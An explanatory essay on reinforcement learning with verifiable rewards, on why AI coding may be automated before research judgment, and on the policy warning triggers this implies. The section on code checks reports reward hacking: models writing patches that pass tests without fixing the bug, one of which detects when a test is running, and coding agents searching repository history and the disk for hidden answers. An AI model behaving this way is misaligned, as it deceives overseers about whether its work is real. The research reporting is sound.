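# Verifiable rewards and why AI coding skill may outpace research judgment

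## The claim that coding will be automated before research judgment

AI companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The score is a verifiable reward if a program computes it by checking the outcome, for instance by running tests on code the model wrote. Code suits this method well, so many forecasters expect AI to take over the programming side of AI research first, and to learn later how to decide what to study, which experiments to run and what the results mean.

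Whether coding will be automated before research judgment matters to governments. If it is, AI being able to do all the coding could serve as advance notice that AI will soon do all of AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the letter and listed as an open question how long policymakers would have to decide what to do.

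### One project and its three kinds of work

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models design experiments, includes a sample task about choosing training data for a small language model. The researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages, and must decide which documents to train on and in what order, using at most 500 million tokens and 40 hours on a single graphics processor. The pool mixes news articles and encyclopedia entries with cookie notices, spam and machine-translated pages. It holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, yet every language counts equally in the final score, which is the trained model's average error in predicting text it has not seen.

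The first experiment in Jaffe and Sherburn's worked example gives each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, without filtering. For Zulu, this means going through the whole pool more than four times. Somebody has to write the program that picks the documents, counts the tokens and repeats the data for small languages, then launch the training run, fix whatever breaks and record the error for each language. All of this is coding in the broad sense that they call implementation.

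Designing and interpreting the experiments is different work. The equal split is only a baseline, and the researcher has to decide what to try against it, such as a spam filter, fewer repeats of Zulu, or saving the cleanest text for the end of the run. Every trial uses up some of the 40 hours. If the error for Basque falls slightly, the researcher also has to judge whether the filter caused the drop or it was chance. Experimental taste is skill at making these judgments on a problem that someone else has already chosen.

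Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problem when they wrote this task, so nobody who works on it has to. In a company, someone has to decide whether to spend time and processors on selecting multilingual text or on a new model design, and may find out only much later whether the decision was right. Making that decision is problem choice, which together with experimental taste makes up research judgment. Much of the literature calls research judgment "research taste".

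Coding and research judgment are less naturally separate than they seem. To keep them apart, Jaffe and Sherburn use one agent to design experiments and another to code them, with two monitoring models to enforce the separation. The designing agent may not dictate code. The coding agent must reject any description so vague that it would have to make a research decision itself, and its reports may not explain results or propose next steps. A person who does both jobs follows no such rules. Still, the forecasts mostly rely on some version of this split. IFP says that models of research automation typically assume two broad skills, software engineering and research taste.

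### The milestones, and what could measure them

The split between coding and judgment is central to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. The accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as a company's top coder. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing budget. So a company with 1,000 researchers could run 30,000 agents, and a job that takes its best programmer 30 hours would take an agent one hour. An agent's speed is measured by how quickly it finishes tasks, not by how quickly it writes. The definition covers implementing experiments but not thinking them up or ranking them.

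That is a demanding standard, since a company could hand all its coding to AI well before the AI was that fast and efficient. By December 2025 the forecasters had moved to a milestone with a weaker efficiency requirement, the Automated Coder. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines it as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. If it were dropped into the present day and given 5% of the project's computing power, the project would go as fast with only AI coders as with only human coders. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company past that point could still employ engineers who do useful work, because the comparison is between losing all the engineers and losing all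 the AI.

The later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland defined it with the same multiples as the superhuman coder, but applied them to the whole job of the best human AI researcher. Under the December 2025 model, the AI's research judgment must match that of a staff on which every researcher is as skilled as the top one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe the milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI alone than have the world's best human team with no AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that between the two milestones, elite human scientists will most likely manage large teams of AI agents that rapidly carry out the scientists' ideas.

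None of these definitions includes a way to measure how near a milestone is. The usual proxy has been time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model. If a model's 50% horizon is eight hours, it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours. The same model has a shorter horizon at 80% than at 50%. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, and about every 135 days in 2025.

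The horizon a model would need to count as an Automated Coder is far from clear. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project forecasters, cut his median guess for the required 80% horizon from three years to one. By August, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group doubted whether any finite horizon would be enough. Part of the difficulty is that, on a natural reading, a model is a better choice than a person for coding tasks much shorter than its horizon and a worse one for tasks much longer, so a model that beat people at every length would have no finite horizon. The group now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up a company's programmers, which is closer to what the milestone is about but harder to measure.

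A warning trigger is a measured event, fixed in advance, after which someone must inform a government or the government must act. AI companies already have something similar for their own conduct. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "tripwire capabilities", abilities that could pose catastrophic risks and would call for strong and possibly costly safeguards if they appeared. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a relatively detailed framework along these lines. For automated AI research, IFP similarly proposes that if a company's activity crosses certain thresholds, policy should encourage the company to move resources towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI. A trigger tied to coding might fire when a model reached a chosen time horizon, or when a company met the test for an Automated Coder. The lead time would then run from that moment to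 the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms the reasoning fits in five lines.

1. Training works best where a program can check the outcome cheaply.
2. A program can check code, but it mostly cannot check research judgment.
3. So AI takes over coding first.
4. The gap before AI takes over research judgment is long enough for a government to act in.
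5. So a trigger tied to coding ability gives early warning.

The lines that begin with "so" are inferences that rely on additional assumptions, and they can be false even if everything above them is true.

The claim rests on the premise that AI learns a task more easily when solutions are easy to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* argues that how easily an AI can learn a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable in this sense when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks quality with little noise, and the check grades solutions by degree instead of only passing or failing them. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), similarly says that a model can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and get a score for each. The premise would be wrong if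 models improved as fast on tasks that no program can check as on tasks that a program can. That could happen if skill gained on checkable tasks carried over to the others, or if some other kind of score worked nearly as well.

**Code can be checked in a way that research judgment mostly cannot.** Kokotajlo and Lifland write that code can be judged by whether it passes all the test cases, while research has to be judged by whether it contributes substantially to the field. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of how well models judge research proposals, gives the example of AI safety, where much of the work involves forecasting risks from systems that do not exist yet. No verifiable reward covers such forecasts, and choosing a poor direction at the start can waste a great deal of time.

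This premise could be wrong about either skill. Some coding is hard to check, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of secure, clean code that faithfully captures what the scientist in charge intended. Research judgment can also be easy to check in some cases. The multilingual project is measured by its error on unseen text, which depends on every decision about which experiment to run. A developer with thousands of such projects would have a verifiable reward for experimental taste, but not for problem choice, because the error doesn't show whether a different project would have been more valuable. Kokotajlo and Lifland also imagine asking a model to predict an experiment's result before it runs, or asking a model whose training data ends six months ago to name the most promising breakthroughs since then, but they say the right answers for such exercises seem really hard to get.

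The claim that coding will be automated before research judgment is partly true by definition. Coding is part of AI research, so an AI that can do all of AI research can already code, and a superhuman coder cannot arrive after a Superhuman AI Researcher. The claim could still be false if AI already has research judgment by the time coding is automated. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that it won't, because coding is easier to evaluate and there is so much existing code to learn from. But coding skill could improve faster than research judgment and still take longer to automate if it has further to go, and the last few kinds of programming task might be especially hard to automate.

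The claim would be wrong if the first superhuman coder were also a full researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this a 15% chance, because people have a poor record of guessing which skills would be hard to automate, and because both jobs may draw on the same general ability to plan and to notice when one is stuck. A reader commenting on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* suggests that coding ability and research taste might be two ends of one spectrum, running from small tasks to large ones, in which case research taste may not be a separate skill.

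**The gap is long enough.** In that model, the length of the gap depends mainly on how good the AI's judgment is when coding is automated, how quickly that judgment improves, and how much automated coding speeds up the research. The last factor weakens the premise, because automated coding helps close the gap it opens. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a gap of about four years if humans did the remaining research unaided (excluding the case of no gap at all), and a median of about four months with AI coders helping. The premise fails if the gap is shorter than the time a government needs to confirm the signal, decide on a response and put it into force, so testing the premise requires an estimate of that time as well.

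A long gap between the automation of coding and the automation of research judgment is useful only if someone notices when it begins. A coding trigger can give early warning, but it has to measure the most capable model a company has, released or not, and its threshold has to be at or below the level at which AI takes over the coding. If the threshold were too high or the data were old, the trigger would fire after most of the lead time had gone. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on the automation of AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies, and that the early transparency laws did not focus on indicators of it. In its comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR urged the government to measure how far the leading developers had automated their research.

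It could also be a false alarm. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would be a scientific problem that better engineering alone would not solve. If the missing ideas took many years to find, the alarm would sound long before an automated researcher arrived.

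## How models are trained on checkable outcomes, and why code suits this

The argument that coding comes first starts from the claim that training works best where a program can check the outcome. *NousCoder-14B*, from the AI company Nous Research, is a small example. The company trained Qwen3-14B, an existing model with 14 billion parameters, on 24,000 problems from programming contests. A solution to one of these problems has to give the right output for every test input, within limits on time and memory.

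### One training step

The model first writes eight programs for the same problem. They differ because the model picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it computes. Each problem has hundreds of tests on average, and each program runs against them in its own sealed container. An automatic check then scores the program, without a person reading the code or a second model grading it. A program scores 1 if it passes every test and −1 if it gives a wrong answer on any test, takes longer than 15 seconds or uses more than 4 gigabytes of memory.

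What matters for training is how each score compares with the other seven. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, give the usual formula, in which attempt *i* with score *r* gets a group-relative advantage *A*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Suppose two of the eight programs pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing program gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 gives the same advantages.

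The update then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the two passing programs more likely and those of the six failing ones less likely, by an amount that depends on the advantage. A cap on how much one update can change the probabilities keeps a few lucky attempts from distorting the model. Because the score covers the whole program, a clumsy line in a passing program is reinforced as much as the clever line that made it work, and training comes to favor the clever line only over many attempts.

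| Programs that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Training reinforces a passing program most strongly when few of the eight programs pass. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

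Nous Research ran this loop for four days on 48 of Nvidia's B200 processors. Accuracy on contest problems outside the training set rose from 60.8% to 67.9%. By a very rough conversion, the write-up's author, a former contestant, had taken nearly two years to raise his or her contest rating by as much. However, the author needed only about 1,000 problems to do it, while the model needed 24,000. Larger runs use the same loop. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia trained a model to fix software bugs. Each training step used 16 tasks with 64 attempts at each, and one attempt could take 200 rounds of reading files, editing them and running commands.

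The DeepSeekMath paper introduced the group comparison in 2024. This comparison replaced a second network, often as large as the model being trained, that older methods trained to predict scores. The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the same year. OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, showed that such training on a large scale makes models much better at problems that need many steps of reasoning.

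### Credit for near misses

About 10,000 of Nous Research's 24,000 problems were useless for training because the untrained model already solved them every time. A pass-or-fail score gives the least information on hard tasks, where the model has the most to learn, because its attempts often all fail. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) point out in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that if each attempt passes with probability *q*, all eight attempts at a task get the same score with probability *q*⁸ + (1 − *q*)⁸. That is 43% for a task the model solves one time in ten, and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty.

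Code can earn partial credit because a test suite is many small checks, and a program can pass some of them. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which sells training tasks, scored each attempt by the fraction of requested behaviours that worked. An attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements scored 0.25. But an attempt that met all 12 and broke something that had worked before scored zero, so the model couldn't earn reward by breaking old features to add new ones. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open-weight model, on 1,700 tasks this way, and it improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. On one that asks for new features in existing software, its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. Before training, the model's typical failed attempt on that benchmark already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, but pass-or-fail scoring would have given it the same score as an empty file.

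Partial credit alone can also fail. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a small model on puzzles in a programming language they had invented, where it had failed in all 128 attempts. Pass-or-fail scoring produced no improvement, as the formula predicts. Scoring by the fraction of tests passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with almost no complete solutions. Training succeeded when it started with partial credit and then switched to pass-or-fail. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved under 1% of the puzzles. It then abruptly learned the method and went on to solve all of them.

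### Testing code against five conditions

A usable reward has to be cheap, fast, accurate, plentiful and hard to cheat. Code does very well on cost and speed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that a program returns the same score every time, instantly and at almost no cost, whereas a model that grades answers has to be trained and run, and has blind spots that the model being trained can find.

Code may take longer to check when it runs a machine learning experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) used reinforcement learning on tasks where each attempt trains a small predictor. Quick attempts finished sooner, so they supplied more of the updates. On one text classification task, the agent settled on a method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower methods reached 0.65. Yang and colleagues corrected the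 bias toward quick attempts by weighting each update by how long the attempt had run, but slow attempts still take just as long to run.

The supply of tasks depends on the kind of code. Nous Research's 24,000 problems were already a significant part of all the contest problems available in a suitable format, and its write-up suggests that the supply is nearly used up. Ordinary software is a much larger source. A developer can restore code to its state before a bug was fixed, give the model the bug report and keep the tests hidden. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents do much of the work of building these tasks. A developer can also plant a bug in working code and use the original code as the answer.

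Checks on code are less accurate than their reputation suggests, because a test suite tries only some of the possible inputs. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. For 22.4% of 49 widely used tasks, the model wrote a passing patch that behaved differently from the true fix. With a stronger model, the figure rose to 57.8%. One of these patches checked whether a test was running and skipped the repair only if it was.

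Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, differed from the reference fix and gone into a public training set. Reviewing models classified 6.9% of them as wrong. One of these dropped the security checks from a login service, and another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it was supposed to load. No person labelled these cases, and the share would have been higher using a second reviewing model's labels.

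How much damage such errors do depends on their kind. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi separate random errors from errors that a model can learn to trigger. With random errors, the training signal shrinks by a simple factor:

$$J = 1 - (\text{share of wrong answers accepted}) - (\text{share of right answers rejected})$$

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has *J* = 0.7 (the 80% of right answers it accepts minus the 10% of wrong ones), and errors at this level mostly just slow learning. In one experiment, researchers reversed the scores on 40% of the maths questions, and the model's accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct scores. A flaw that the model can exploit is far worse. When researchers planted one in a checker so that the word "python" could earn a pass, accuracy on arithmetic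 tasks ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

Leaky tests in real training sets seem to do relatively little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on weak and stronger tests for programming exercises. The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points, but accuracy on fresh problems differed by only 0.2 points. About half of the 2,821 programs that seemed to have wrongly passed the weak tests were acceptable, and the fault lay in the stronger tests or elsewhere. The exercises were short, though, which gives a model little room to cheat.

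Longer tasks give models more opportunity for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found this behavior by accident while looking for hard training tasks. Gui ran nine coding models on 20 bugs and feature requests from large projects such as Linux, in a sealed environment with every trace of the answer removed. Nearly all the models searched for the answer anyway. They typically made an honest attempt first, and when that stalled, they searched the project's history for the later fix, then its raw storage, then the rest of the disk. They rarely did this on easy tasks. Gui attributes the habit to earlier training environments where the answer had been left accessible, which seems likely, though the experiment doesn't test it.

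Some qualities of code never enter the score. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) says that building web pages takes aesthetic judgment, while tests can settle whether a bug is gone. Better tests can measure a few more qualities. *RL with Verifiable Rewards* describes HardTests, whose developers wrote harder tests that catch slow programs as well as wrong ones. Models trained on these tests improved. It is harder to imagine a test for whether the next programmer will understand the code.

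Of the five conditions, code is very strong on cost and speed, strong on supply, and only fair on accuracy and resistance to cheating. The last two get worse as tasks get longer and harder, and an Automated Coder would have to do long, hard tasks.

### New skills or more reliable ones

Researchers dispute whether this training gives a model any new ability. The usual evidence is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A trained model reliably beats the original on the first attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the original often catches up or moves ahead. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that every line of reasoning the trained model uses was already available to the original, which used it less often. Nous Research's results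 give some support to this, with a gain of 7.1 points on one attempt and 3.3 points on eight.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, think this evidence is misleading. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is practically certain to solve it in 256, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256. But it can narrow the range of approaches the model tries, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. When they tracked individual problems through training, they found that the model learned to solve some that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the total fell. Sun and colleagues' work with an invented programming language shows a gain more clearly, because the model went from no successes in 128 attempts to solving every puzzle.

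Other evidence suggests that training changes only a small share of a model's token choices, but that these matter a great deal. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let an untrained model write solutions to competition maths problems and substituted the trained model's choice of token only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the benefit of training. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Exaggerating the untrained model's own preferences gave no consistent gain on these problems, which is some evidence against the view that training only strengthens preferences the model already has.

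The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that errors compound over a long chain of reasoning, so making each step more reliable can let a model solve problems it almost always failed before. If a task has 50 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. In practice, the model gains a new ability without learning any new steps.

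The dispute matters less for coding than it seems to, because long software tasks mostly require getting many familiar steps right. Mehta and colleagues say their own model largely had the knowledge beforehand and learned to complete the tasks. The dispute matters more for research judgment, where the hope would be that skill learned on checkable tasks carries over. The evidence for this is mixed. In earlier work by the same group, training on office tasks with no programming in them raised a coding score from 20.5% to 26.3%. Sun and colleagues found that their models coped with harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but did poorly when a problem called for a different kind of idea.

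### Mathematics as a second checkable field

If checkable outcomes are the reason AI is good at coding, it should also be far ahead in other fields that have them. Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language in which a proof is a program. Lean verifies every step of a proof, while a test suite checks only a sample of a program's behaviour. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement isn't the one the mathematician had in mind.

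The results of 2026 fit the prediction. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI stated its results fully in Lean. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On November 20 Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day.

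Finding such a proof takes research judgment, because someone or something has to decide which intermediate results to aim for, which objects to construct and when to give up on an approach. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize problems like this one partly because they expect "a new type of mathematics has to be created". Lean checks only whether the finished proof holds, not the decisions that led to it, but that is apparently enough for a model to get good at making them. The mathematician Gowers (2026) noted in August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, that the skill isn't confined to a narrow trick such as hunting for counterexamples. He also thought that if models were better than people at everything in mathematics, there would be more of a flood of results. That argument has looked weaker since October.

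Training can therefore improve the judgment a model uses to reach a checkable result, even if no program grades that judgment directly. This strengthens the case for training experimental taste on projects like the multilingual one, though an experiment takes far longer to run than a proof takes to check. The proofs show what the models can do, but they don't establish how much of that ability came from training on checked proofs. Williams also acknowledges that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

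The comparison provides much less support on problem choice. People picked out the Riemann hypothesis long before computers existed. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to their field and to stop behaving as spectators. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published the essay, presents deciding which mathematics is interesting as a last role for humans. That is a claim about who should decide, and AI could still be able to choose well, though correct proofs are no evidence that it can.

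Mathematics also shows that a quality nobody scores, such as readability, can suffer. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can be sure the theorem is true, but they still can't tell whether the proof contains new ideas.

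### Other reasons coding might be ahead

Checkable outcomes are only one possible reason that AI coding skill is ahead of research judgment. Models may also be better at coding because they have an enormous amount of human code to learn from, because companies pay well for programming, or because AI laboratories are full of programmers who use their own products. If one of these is the real reason, this lead may be less stable than the argument assumes.

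Plentiful data can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues' model mastered a programming language for which no human examples existed. Williams thinks the Riemann proof alone probably contains more Lean than people have ever written. But both models had already learned ordinary programming or mathematics from text, and without some early success the training loop has nothing to reinforce, even with a good checker. Models seem to get their initial ability from data and then improve by training against the checker.

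Commercial demand is harder to separate from checkability, because good checkers cost money. Rajan notes that the maintainers of one coding benchmark spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Surge AI has experts write its tasks and hidden tests by hand. Code is easy to check partly because many people have paid to make it so, and they might do the same for other work if it became valuable enough. But AI has advanced at least as dramatically in proofs, which have almost no market. Developers may have worked on proofs for prestige rather than revenue.

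AI companies' own use of their models is the weakest rival explanation for why coding skill may outpace research judgment. An AI company also has good reason to want help choosing experiments, and its researchers would notice bad advice as surely as its programmers notice bad code. If research judgment still lags, lack of interest is a poor explanation.

The most plausible explanation for coding's lead is that training data gave models a good start and code is easy to check, while demand led to better checks. One could test this by comparing programming work that has good tests with programming work, such as web design, that is just as common and well paid but has to be judged by eye. The explanation matters because a lead that came from spending could shrink as soon as the laboratories moved their budgets, whereas one that came from easy checking would last until somebody found a reward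 for research judgment that works nearly as well as a test suite.

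## Rewarding research judgment: the obstacles and the ways round them

A program can measure some results of good research judgment, such as how far a change to a training recipe lowers a model's error. But these measurements are awkward to use as training scores. Each one takes hours of computing, is affected by chance, and rarely shows which of the researcher's decisions made the difference. The results of choosing a particular research problem may take years to arrive, and researchers disagree about what a good result would look like.

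### The price of one score

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, ran 2,653 experiments, each testing a change to a standard way of training or running a language model. The experiments took 171,862 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour), or about 65 each. The computing time varied a lot with the kind of research, even though all the models were small.

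| Kind of experiment | Experiments | GPU-hours per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a model that is already trained | 555 | 16 |
| Training a 149-million-parameter model from scratch (Nanochat) | 132 | 20 |
| Teaching maths to a 1.7-billion-parameter model by distillation | 280 | 37 |
| Training a 153-million-parameter model from scratch (Qwen3) | 132 | 117 |
| Reinforcement learning on code with a 7-billion-parameter model | 149 | 407 |

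Reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of scores. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost of a training run with 100 updates, each using 32 research situations and eight proposals per situation, or 25,600 proposals in total. Testing each proposal on a 486-million-parameter model takes about 45 GPU-hours, so the scores alone would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost over $16 million. By comparison, Nous Research's whole training run for its coding model took about 4,600 GPU-hours.

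Lin and colleagues' estimate allows one run per proposal, and one run often can't show which of two ideas is better. If a researcher trains the same model twice with the same recipe, the two errors differ slightly, because the starting values and the order of the data are random. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one idea really is better than another by half the standard deviation of this run-to-run variation. To detect the difference, the researcher needs this many runs of each idea:

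$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.5^2} \approx 63$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. At 40 GPU-hours a run, 63 runs of each of the two ideas take about 5,000 GPU-hours. This produces a single training label, which records that one idea is better than the other.

Labels can be useful for training even when they are less certain than a scientist would want. If each idea in the example gets only one run, the better idea comes out ahead about 64% of the time, so about 36% of the labels are wrong. By Gupta and Joshi's formula, such labels carry a signal of *J* = 1 − 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.28. The number of labels needed grows as 1/*J*², so very roughly 13 of them are worth one certain label. Producing those 13 would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. It is therefore better to run many pairs of ideas once than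 a few pairs many times, but the equivalent of one certain label would still take more than a fifth as many GPU-hours as Nous Research's entire training run.

### Rewarding ideas by running them

The most direct way to reduce the computing required is to keep the experiments short. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, propose research ideas in plain language. A coding model turned each idea into a program, and the result of running it became the score. One problem was to train a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes on eight processors, and the other was to find a better way to teach maths to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Si and colleagues used the same group comparison that works for code, but with 128 or 256 ideas in a group. Scoring one group for the language-model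 problem took 1,024 processors at once.

Average scores rose, as they do in training on code. On the maths problem, the average idea's accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, still much worse than the 48.0% that the original method scored unchanged. The best score in each round showed no upward trend on either problem. Si and colleagues argue that the best idea is what matters, since science gains more from one breakthrough than from many safe proposals.

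An experiment that crashed scored zero, and ideas from longer reasoning crashed more often, probably because they were more complicated. As a result, the model learned during training to reason less and propose simpler ideas. On the language-model problem, 51 of the first 128 ideas were one of two easy changes, either swapping one standard normalization step for another or averaging saved copies of the model. After 68 rounds, 119 of 128 ideas were one of these two changes. Some of the rise in the average score probably came from proposing ideas that ran without crashing. The score also measured the idea and the programming together, so a good idea with a bug in its code scored the same as a bad one.

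Si and colleagues also used the same experiments without training a model. Over ten rounds, they showed frontier models of the time the results of earlier ideas and asked for better ones. This search reached 69.4% on the maths problem, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford class given the same assignment. On the language-model problem, it cut the time to reach a target error from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the human record was 2.1 minutes. The results were evidently informative enough to lead to better ideas, at least with stronger models than Qwen3-30B, so part of the problem was a training method that rewards a good average. Si and colleagues tried penalizing similar ideas, but saw no clear gain in the first rounds and stopped early.

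Short experiments also don't measure exactly what a company wants to know, because a change that helps a small model in its first 25 minutes of training may do nothing for a large model that trains for months. Si and colleagues didn't test whether their best ideas still worked at larger scales.

### Predicting results instead of running experiments

A cheaper option is to have a model predict an experiment's result and use the prediction as the score. To test such predictions, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a description of an experimental setup and a proposed change, and asked how much the change would help. They compared its ranking of the proposals with the ranking by real results, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The correlation averaged 0.51 across five kinds of research when the model had no past results, and 0.77 when its prompt included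 records of earlier experiments from the same setup.

Records from other setups also helped, though less. In a separate test on training models from scratch, they raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. But they can also mislead. A newer optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training) had mostly helped in other setups, so a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of it would help Nanochat. Nanochat already used that optimizer, however, and the variant made it worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly, without any records. *MLE-World* (2026) applies the same approach to code, with a model that predicts a machine learning program's output, including whether the program will crash and what score it will get.

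Lin and colleagues, an overlapping group, built a training method called LM2LM around such a predictor. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the way small language models are built and trained. GPT-6 Sol, with 100 real results in its prompt, predicted the gain from each proposal. The reward included a bonus for unusual ideas and a penalty for repeats, which should counter the kind of collapse that Si and colleagues saw. Three times during training, they ran some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest and added the real results to its prompt. The method used 200 real experiments in total. Generating the training data cost about $40,000, whereas Lin and colleagues estimate that running every proposal would have cost $16 million.

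Lin and colleagues then tested the trained model on new tasks by actually running its proposals. The table gives the results for ordinary language models, which predict text one token at a time. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, a unit of prediction error.

| Source of the proposals | Average gain of four proposals | Best gain of four | Proposals that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
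| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 11.4 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained, with 300 past results | 4.0 | 16.5 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 8.8 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past results | 6.2 | 11.3 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM training | 17.1 | 23.4 | 39% |

The trained model made better proposals than GPT-6 Sol, the much stronger model whose predictions had trained it. Apparently GPT-6 Sol only had to be good enough at ranking ideas, and didn't need to be good at coming up with them. The trained model's advantage was even larger in a test on a family of models that Lin and colleagues had kept out of training. Training Qwen3.8-27B just to imitate 300 past proposals, or only the successful ones, made its proposals worse on average.

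These results are much better than Si and colleagues', but they don't show whether training can produce outstanding ideas. The best of four proposals is an easier test than the best of 128, because it tends to rise whenever the average does. The gap between the average and the best of four also shrank from 19 points to 6, so the trained model's proposals had become more alike in quality.

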